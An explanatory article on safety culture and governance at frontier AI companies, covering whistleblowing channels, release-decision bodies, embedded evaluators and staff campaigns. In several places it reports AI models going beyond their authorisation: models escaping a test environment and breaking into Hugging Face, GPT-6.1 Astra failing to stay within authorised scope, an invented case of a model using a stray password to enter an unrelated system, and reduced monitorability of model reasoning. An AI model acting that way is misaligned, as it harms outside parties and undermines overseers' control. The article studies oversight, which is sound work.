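# Safety culture inside AI companies and staff advocacy for outside regulation

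## Who decides on safety at an AI company, and how staff can influence them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No US agency licenses these models before they go on sale, so the developer largely decides whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or sell. Employees prepare these decisions and sometimes disagree with them. Since 2024, some have objected internally, signed open letters, backed legislation, resigned publicly or taken what they knew to the authorities. Their chances of success depend on their company's habits and on who has the formal authority to say no.

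### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety issues overriding priority and the attention they deserve. Management supplies part of this through policies, resources and clear lines of responsibility. The rest depends on how staff respond, and the group warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

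Two of the group's demands transfer easily to AI. Safety must be able to override production and project schedules, and a large organisation should have an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added long lists of questions they could use to examine their own practice. Later writers have not settled on one definition of safety culture. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here". For an AI company, a workable definition is the shared habits and incentives that decide whether people notice, report and act on hazards.

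The British psychologist James Reason described safety culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In such a culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own, because the organisation treats them fairly. It punishes recklessness, tolerates honest mistakes and lets everyone know roughly where the line is. It also learns from reports by making changes. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, appealed to the same idea of fairness in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the norms of the time, and argued that their former colleagues could now only guess which conduct was safe.

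In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can gradually become unsafe while its people follow the rules. NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for such damage, but each safe return made it seem more normal, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

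A related claim about culture is central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Bonta counts the attack among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated testing. If the figure of 80 is correct, Vaughan's question would be how staff and managers interpreted the other 79 incidents at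 the time.

### Voice, exit and the forms of speaking up

People who think their organisation is going wrong can try to change it or leave. The usual terms for these options, voice and exit, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its sharpest critics.

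Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, used both voice and exit. He disagreed with the company's leadership for some time, then resigned in May 2024 and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. His exit was also an act of voice, and it reached a much larger audience than he had inside the company.

Press reports tend to run together several ways of speaking up that carry very different risks for the speaker:

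- An internal objection stays inside the company, for example a memo to a manager or a complaint through a reporting channel (a defined route for raising concerns).
- Public advocacy is open argument for a policy or a law, and it need not reveal anything confidential.
- A leak passes confidential material to an outsider without permission, usually anonymously.
- A legally protected disclosure meets a statute's conditions on what the person reports and to whom. It may breach a confidentiality agreement and still be lawful, and under some laws a report to one's own employer qualifies.

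In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is anyone who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, but the law protects only some of them. Whether talking to outsiders is ordinary work or a breach depends on what the company has authorised, which can be unclear. Korbak and his co-authors deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs whose reasoning humans would find harder to monitor. Balesni was, however, talking to people outside OpenAI about limits on such designs. He regarded this as his job, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing some of its rules on outside contact that summer.

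### Who can approve, delay or stop a model

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to launch a model. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's published safety policy, describes the procedure and ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Staff test a model and write a report on its capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, they write another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, receives both reports and can recommend launching, testing further or adding protections. Altman or his delegate then decides, and may accept any remaining risk.

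OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Under the rules, the group has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. The framework does not identify the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025. The IAEA demands an independent unit that reports high up. The group does report high up, but its independence is harder to defend because its members are appointed by the people whose decisions they review.

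OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. The company set it up in May 2024, within weeks of Leike's departure, with Altman among its leaders. By September Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI's new corporate structure, according to Fortune (2025).

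The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. It is formally outside the business, although Bret Taylor chairs both boards. For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the most serious risks, under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

These arrangements may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had just slowed work on a model called Astra because it might be good at cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out that OpenAI did not say who had made that decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether it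 was the advisory group, the committee or Altman.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. It is less clear how much control this gives the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque body that can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives a narrower reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the trust can elect and remove its directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

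The trust has also not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive to break a tie. After the share sale, the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Other employees will have their own share class, with votes only on limited matters. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

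Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers decisions about particular models. In versions before 3.0, the chief executive made these decisions together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 added a requirement that the board and the trust both approve when Anthropic goes ahead partly on a "marginal risk" argument, an argument based on how much danger its model adds to what already exists. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers.

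Google DeepMind has no counterpart to the trust or the Foundation. It is a unit of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a listed company with an ordinary board. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google named internal councils that would review and approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold, but did not say which council would make the final decision.

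| Developer | Body | Power over a release | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Approves, delays or stops | Company board, under the Foundation's control |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends only | Company leadership |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Reviews; can delay | Foundation board |
| OpenAI | Board | Can reverse a decision | The Foundation's charitable mission, which state attorneys general police |
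| Anthropic | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer (before version 3.0) | Approves, delays or stops | Board |
| Anthropic | Board, with its safety and risk committee | Can overrule management; must approve in marginal-risk cases | The trust (four seats) and other shareholders (three) |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve in marginal-risk cases; otherwise acts through board seats | Its own trustees, who elect their successors |
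| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils (2025 rules) | Approve the response to a threshold warning | Google management |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive | Approves, delays or stops | Google's chief executive, then Alphabet's board |

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the company has trained it, measured it and perhaps used it internally. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not agreed on transparency norms and that the public lacked information in areas including safety practices and testing before release. It recommended whistleblower protection as one remedy. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem because it involved an unreleased model, whose behaviour no customer could have noticed beforehand.

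In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to open some of its internal material to four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may receive access that outsiders normally lack, including intermediate versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the engineers who did the work.

Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an engineer tells Apollo about a hazard, the public may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something. Thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

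### What different staff know and can block

Employees also have incomplete information. OpenAI's staff may request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity, leaving no single team with an overview of all the risks. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team.

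Safety researchers usually know the most about how a model behaves. Korbak, for instance, had worked on why Astra-class models had dropped in monitorability, the degree to which humans can follow a model's reasoning well enough to detect misbehaviour. Wang had co-led the programme that produces safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Work like this feeds into the reports that an advisory group relies on. A researcher can slow a launch by finding a problem or insisting on another test, but has no vote on the outcome.

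Product and infrastructure engineers are more likely to know the launch date, which safeguards are running and what the logs contain. They can slow work down in practical ways. OpenAI's controls on the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained system, include approval by more than one person. In August 2026 the company kept many Astra workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, and engineers have to do the work to meet it. One engineer who refuses a task causes a delay at most, since a manager can usually reassign it.

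Policy and legal staff see what the company tells legislators and promises regulators. They cannot normally delay a model's release, but they can affect the rules that later models must meet. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the document the company uses to meet Californian and European requirements.

Executives see the test results alongside the budget and the release calendar, and only they and the board can stop a launch outright. They also have the most to lose from a delay. An internal advocate, an employee who works to change the company's position on a safety or policy question, has to persuade them or reach someone who can overrule them. After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tried to reach such people by addressing their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

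Staff can influence safety decisions in several ways. They can raise a concern with a manager or through a reporting channel, though this depends on the concern reaching someone who can act. They can organise a joint letter or petition, such as the one 394 OpenAI employees signed on pacing, the deliberate control of how fast frontier AI develops. They can also campaign for external governance, meaning laws, audits and international agreements that would bind their employer whoever runs it. Those who have given up on persuasion from within can resign and explain why in public. Those with evidence of danger or wrongdoing can take it to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, though the law protects them in only some of those cases.

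## How a safety concern moves through a company

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI is testing a model that the company plans to launch in three weeks. She asks it to repair a program. In four of two hundred runs, the model finds a password in a stray file and uses it to enter a system unrelated to the task. This could be an early sign of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, or the test could be badly built, and she cannot tell which on her own.

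This case is invented, but OpenAI does have rules for handling one like it. Her finding would normally go to her team lead, then the Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or his delegate, and perhaps the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can stall at any of these steps without anyone breaking a rule.

### From the test result to the board

The capabilities report that staff write under the *Preparedness Framework* can also include observations that affect how to interpret the results. OpenAI requires a report for every frontier model it plans to release, and for agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance what its models can do. The researcher could therefore include the password episode if she thinks four runs are enough to justify a paragraph, but with three weeks left, she may not have time to find out whether they are.

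How her colleagues classify the episode also matters. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If her colleagues treat the result as a sign of hacking skill, it counts towards a cybersecurity threshold. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. If they treat the result as a model evading its limits, it falls into a "research category", which OpenAI wants to study further but has set no threshold for.

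The concern then goes to the team lead. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly, but sets no fixed time limit. OpenAI tells staff that ordinary research and launch discussions are often the best place to raise a safety concern, because judging one takes a lot of context. That is reasonable, since few people outside the team could say whether four runs in two hundred matter. But it leaves the first judgement to a team lead who may also be responsible for the launch date.

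Self-censorship can also stop the concern at this stage. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues meant well, reasoned soundly and debated the decision meaningfully. It tells them that, if so, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, but it still encourages them to raise safety concerns. A new hire who likes her team might well remember only the first piece of advice and keep her concern to herself.

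If the result reaches the Safety Advisory Group, the group can recommend deeper research before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. Deeper research would be the obvious choice for the password case, but it is also the choice most likely to delay the launch.

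The chief executive can reject that recommendation and still be following the framework. He might point to a competitor, since OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's reasoning, but the framework doesn't require anyone to reply to the researcher.

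The directors are in a better position to ignore the launch calendar. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed its restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The group considers the most important to be a requirement that the operating company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. However, the framework has no rule on when management must bring a disagreement to the board's safety committee, so an executive who considers the matter closed has little reason to mention it.

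### Going around the team lead

If her lead shelves the finding, the researcher can take it to OpenAI's Compliance team. She can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance consults people who know the subject and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the advisory group or the board committee. On paper, a concern can therefore reach directors without going through the chief executive.

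When an employee raises a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, but it does not judge their decision. If the executives have seen the four runs and still want to launch, Compliance can treat this as a business decision that involved the proper people. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and warns that employees will not always be fully satisfied with the result.

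Reports of misconduct get a firmer procedure than safety concerns, with an investigator and deadlines. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and counts only illegal acts and intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct. This makes it hard to tell which kind of report to file, because an employee who notices that a team has skipped a required test will rarely know whether the team did it on purpose. In the framework, OpenAI also promises to track and "appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the review of safety concerns isn't a formal investigation.

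The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company. The 2026 version runs to 13 pages and meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, according to the group's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. The new version still offers no appeal against the outcome and no direct route to the board committee, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and the executives. AIWI noted that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. The group still advises insiders to consult their own lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, but few people would do that over what they still regard as an ordinary research question.

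Anthropic has a separate procedure for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version differs from OpenAI's rules mainly in what the board learns.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or Integrity Line | Ordinary discussions first, then Compliance or Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
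| What happens | Fact-finding and a ruling on whether someone broke a rule | Check on who is deciding and what they know | Investigation and, if the report proves correct, corrective action |
| Time limits | Aim to acknowledge in 2 business days; update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | None | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| What the board learns | Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | Safety and Security Committee hears if Compliance escalates | Quarterly update on all reports; prompt notice if a proven breach involves a material safety risk |

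The choice of recipient matters at Anthropic because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so an employee may be reporting a decision the officer approved. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Like OpenAI, Anthropic promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation.

AIWI pointed out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its scaling policy, while unpublished policies deal with other wrongdoing. Many of the strongest safeguards in the scaling policy are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own. A researcher who thinks the scaling policy is too weak, but that the company has followed it, therefore has no breach to report.

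She would have to use the normal review process. Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, other staff criticise it, and their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide, then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Written dissent therefore routinely reaches the directors, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee. But the directors normally see it after the decision, except where the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, so a finding three weeks before a minor launch could fall between reports.

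Outsiders can see little of how a safety concern moves through Google DeepMind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that when Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework, it replaced the names of its safety councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. Google may have detailed internal rules, but job applicants, regulators and staff at other companies cannot compare them with rules elsewhere.

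### How outsiders measure a speak-up culture

Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On one criterion, "speak-up culture", companies scored well if they promised staff protection from retaliation and a way to report breaches, preferably anonymously.

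Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, each scored 90%. Anthropic earned its score with anonymous reporting, a promise of protection, and a commitment not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. G42 promised anonymous reporting and prompt attention to reports. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no commitment to non-retaliation.

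Stelling and colleagues say eight companies scored 10% or lower, but the five scores above leave only seven: Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia. Even so, most of the industry had written almost nothing on the subject into its frameworks.

OpenAI's 25% score is low partly because the company put its ban on retaliation in its 2024 reporting policy, a separate document that the framework refers to. Including the ban in the framework itself would have some value, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But an employee deciding whether to speak up is unlikely to care which document contains the ban.

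OpenAI does better on a different test. For its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, asked developers whether they had a whistleblowing policy for frontier AI staff and whether the public could read it. OpenAI supplied a link. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published its procedure for breaches of the scaling policy. OpenAI beat xAI on this measure after trailing it by 50 points on the other, mostly because the two measures were based on different documents.

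Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that scoring documents does not measure behaviour, and note that a company with few public commitments may have good internal practice, or the reverse. The scores cannot show whether the researcher with the four odd runs would mention them to her lead, or what the lead would do.

Evidence of how companies behave in practice would have to come from staff or from the reporting systems. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, which fits the gaps in the published rules. Ranking OpenAI against Anthropic on this evidence would require a sample size and results for each company. Companies could also publish how many concerns they receive, how long they take to answer, and how often a report changes a decision. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report such figures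 to the board, staff or public. Anthropic's directors should be receiving some of these figures every quarter.

Even counts of safety reports would be hard to interpret. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. A rise in reports might be good news if it means staff have become more willing to raise concerns.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the best-known case of a deadline cutting into the time for safety tests. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the company's new tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. People who spoke to the newspaper said OpenAI had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of them said the company had basically failed at the process. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the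 launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published its assessment, which rated the model's overall risk "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release.

The 2024 complaint was about how much time researchers had for testing, so the test results don't resolve it. If the researchers had found something strange on the fifth day, they would have had to ask for a delay after the company had announced the date of the celebration. Under that pressure, people may interpret an ambiguous result generously or skip a test that could produce one.

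In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. This is the same kind of finding as in the invented password case. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it is holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. OpenAI says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

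The second decision looks better than the first, but two cases are too few to show that OpenAI's safety culture has improved. In 2024 the danger was hypothetical. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and outside investigators had described how, so releasing a model that went beyond its instructions would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. It is also unclear whether a tester had to fight for the delay or the result alone was enough, which matters to anyone deciding whether to speak up.

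OpenAI's current rules don't make fully clear who must see such a result. The company says in its November statement that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, which OpenAI has been rewriting, that review is required. The weaker wording could describe a new procedure or just be imprecise.

### Embedded evaluators as a second route

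An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has access similar to an employee's, usually inside the company's offices. Their main job is to check systems that outsiders can't test remotely. A researcher with a safety concern can also take it to an evaluator who sits nearby and reads the same logs.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite earlier research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with upper management. They also list employee self-censorship as a risk. Both seem likely, and which is more common probably depends on whether staff can talk to reviewers in private and what happens to them afterwards.

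The first trials were small. In March 2026 one person from the evaluation nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

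The scope of the OpenAI inquiry caused friction among staff, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. In October OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers to assess its safety systems. It is unclear whether this was the summer inquiry or further work. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

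In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. The terms followed on 15 October, after negotiations in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

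This goes well beyond what any company had promised before. In the 2025 evaluation, all 12 frameworks scored zero on allowing outside evaluators to write their reports without suppression. But other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, as does OpenAI.

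Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR, except for categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the basic design of a model). Anthropic says architecture has a high risk of leaking. Architecture is a real trade secret, but it is also what Korbak and Balesni were worried about at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who feared that a new design was hiding a model's reasoning could describe the model's behaviour to METR but could not share the design.

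Employees also have to believe that they can talk to an evaluator safely. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. Even if that is true, staff need to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help employees who fear a manager but not those who are unsure of the rules.

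Charnock and colleagues propose a series of steps for an evaluator whose concern the company ignores. The evaluator would first go to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, whom the company would make formally accountable for its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the company would have to state which recommendations it intended to adopt. If the evaluators took up the case of the researcher with the four odd runs, she would get a public answer, which neither OpenAI's Compliance team nor its advisory group has to give her. Particularly serious concerns that every other mechanism had failed to resolve would go to a government body, though Charnock and colleagues expect that step to come later,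 as embedded assessment matures.

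## Staff campaigns to change a company's own decisions

Managers can easily overrule one researcher who reports an odd test result, but they have more trouble overruling several hundred employees, especially if a competitor would hire them immediately. Staff at Google and OpenAI have run three large campaigns, two over military contracts and one over the dismissal of a chief executive. Only the campaign over the dismissal won all or nearly all of its demands, and it did so by defeating the directors responsible for OpenAI's mission.

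### Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google did not announce the contract, and many employees first heard of it early in 2018, when colleagues discussed it on internal forums and the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google said its software only flagged images for a human to review and was for non-offensive uses. Employees who objected replied that an analyst could use a flagged image to choose a target.

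Staff organised the protest themselves, led by Meredith Whittaker, the head of a research group at Google, among others. In a letter, they asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times published the letter in April 2018. The total later reached about 4,000, a little under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent, Alphabet.

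The signatories did not threaten to quit, but Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned over Maven that spring. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's data from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for more sensitive government work, but executives postponed it.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Pichai did not go as far as the letter had asked. He said Google would keep working with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October Google dropped out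 of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles.

Giving up Maven itself cost Google little. Greene had told staff it was worth $9 million, although internal emails that reached the press showed that Google's sales staff hoped it would lead to much more business. Google also only had to decline a renewal, not break a contract. The $10 billion competition was a larger sacrifice, but Google lacked some of the required security certifications and might not have won.

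Staff pressure led Google to leave Maven, but this had little effect on what the Pentagon could do, because it carried on with other suppliers. The data company Palantir took over much of the work, and the military still uses its Maven Smart System.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making the written promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* describes the removal as quiet, though two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, published a blog post about the revised principles. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

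Google's management had written the pledge and could delete it without asking anyone. Employees in 2018 had wanted a clear and enforceable policy, but Google never gave staff, an outside body or a court the power to enforce the pledge. By 2025 Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

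### The campaign to bring back Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors' duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity came before any duty to investors. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave staff no examples of what Altman had done.

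Over the weekend, executives and employees organised against the dismissal. By Monday morning about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff had signed a letter calling for the board to resign, and by that evening about 95% had. Senior managers were among the first to sign, unlike in the Google campaign. Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and OpenAI reinstated Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced overnight that it would hire both men to run a new research group. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later said publicly that the company would match their pay.

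Employees who quit in protest normally give up a salary, colleagues and a project, but the prospect of jobs at Microsoft meant OpenAI's staff could expect to keep all three. Some may never have wanted to go, as Business Insider later reported that there was little enthusiasm for working at Microsoft and that some people had felt pressure to sign the letter threatening to resign. But the board could not safely assume the staff were bluffing, because by then few employees were still on its side.

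Staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would let employees sell some of their holdings at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to survive a mass departure or a long fight over who ran the company. This doesn't prove that people signed for the money, since many also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly. But most of them had both moral and financial reasons to sign.

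The board gave in late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal and about two days after the letter appeared. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. The signatories had asked for every director to go, and their one concession was that D'Angelo stayed.

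Safety staff did not all take the same side. Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-lead on the long-term safety team, publicly called for the board to resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on that team whom OpenAI dismissed the following spring, has said he did not sign. Most of the other 30 or so employees who did not sign have not publicly explained why, so it is hard to say whether safety researchers were more likely than others to refuse.

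The result has lasted, and Altman is still chief executive three years later. The share sale went ahead, and he rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the earlier directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

People who worry about OpenAI's governance see the episode as the failure of its main safeguard, an unusual board with the power to overrule management and investors. When the board tried to do so, employees with valuable shares and an investor with $13 billion committed undid its decision within a week. Toner said in 2024 that staff had heard only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. On this view, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last when staff were ready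 to leave with him.

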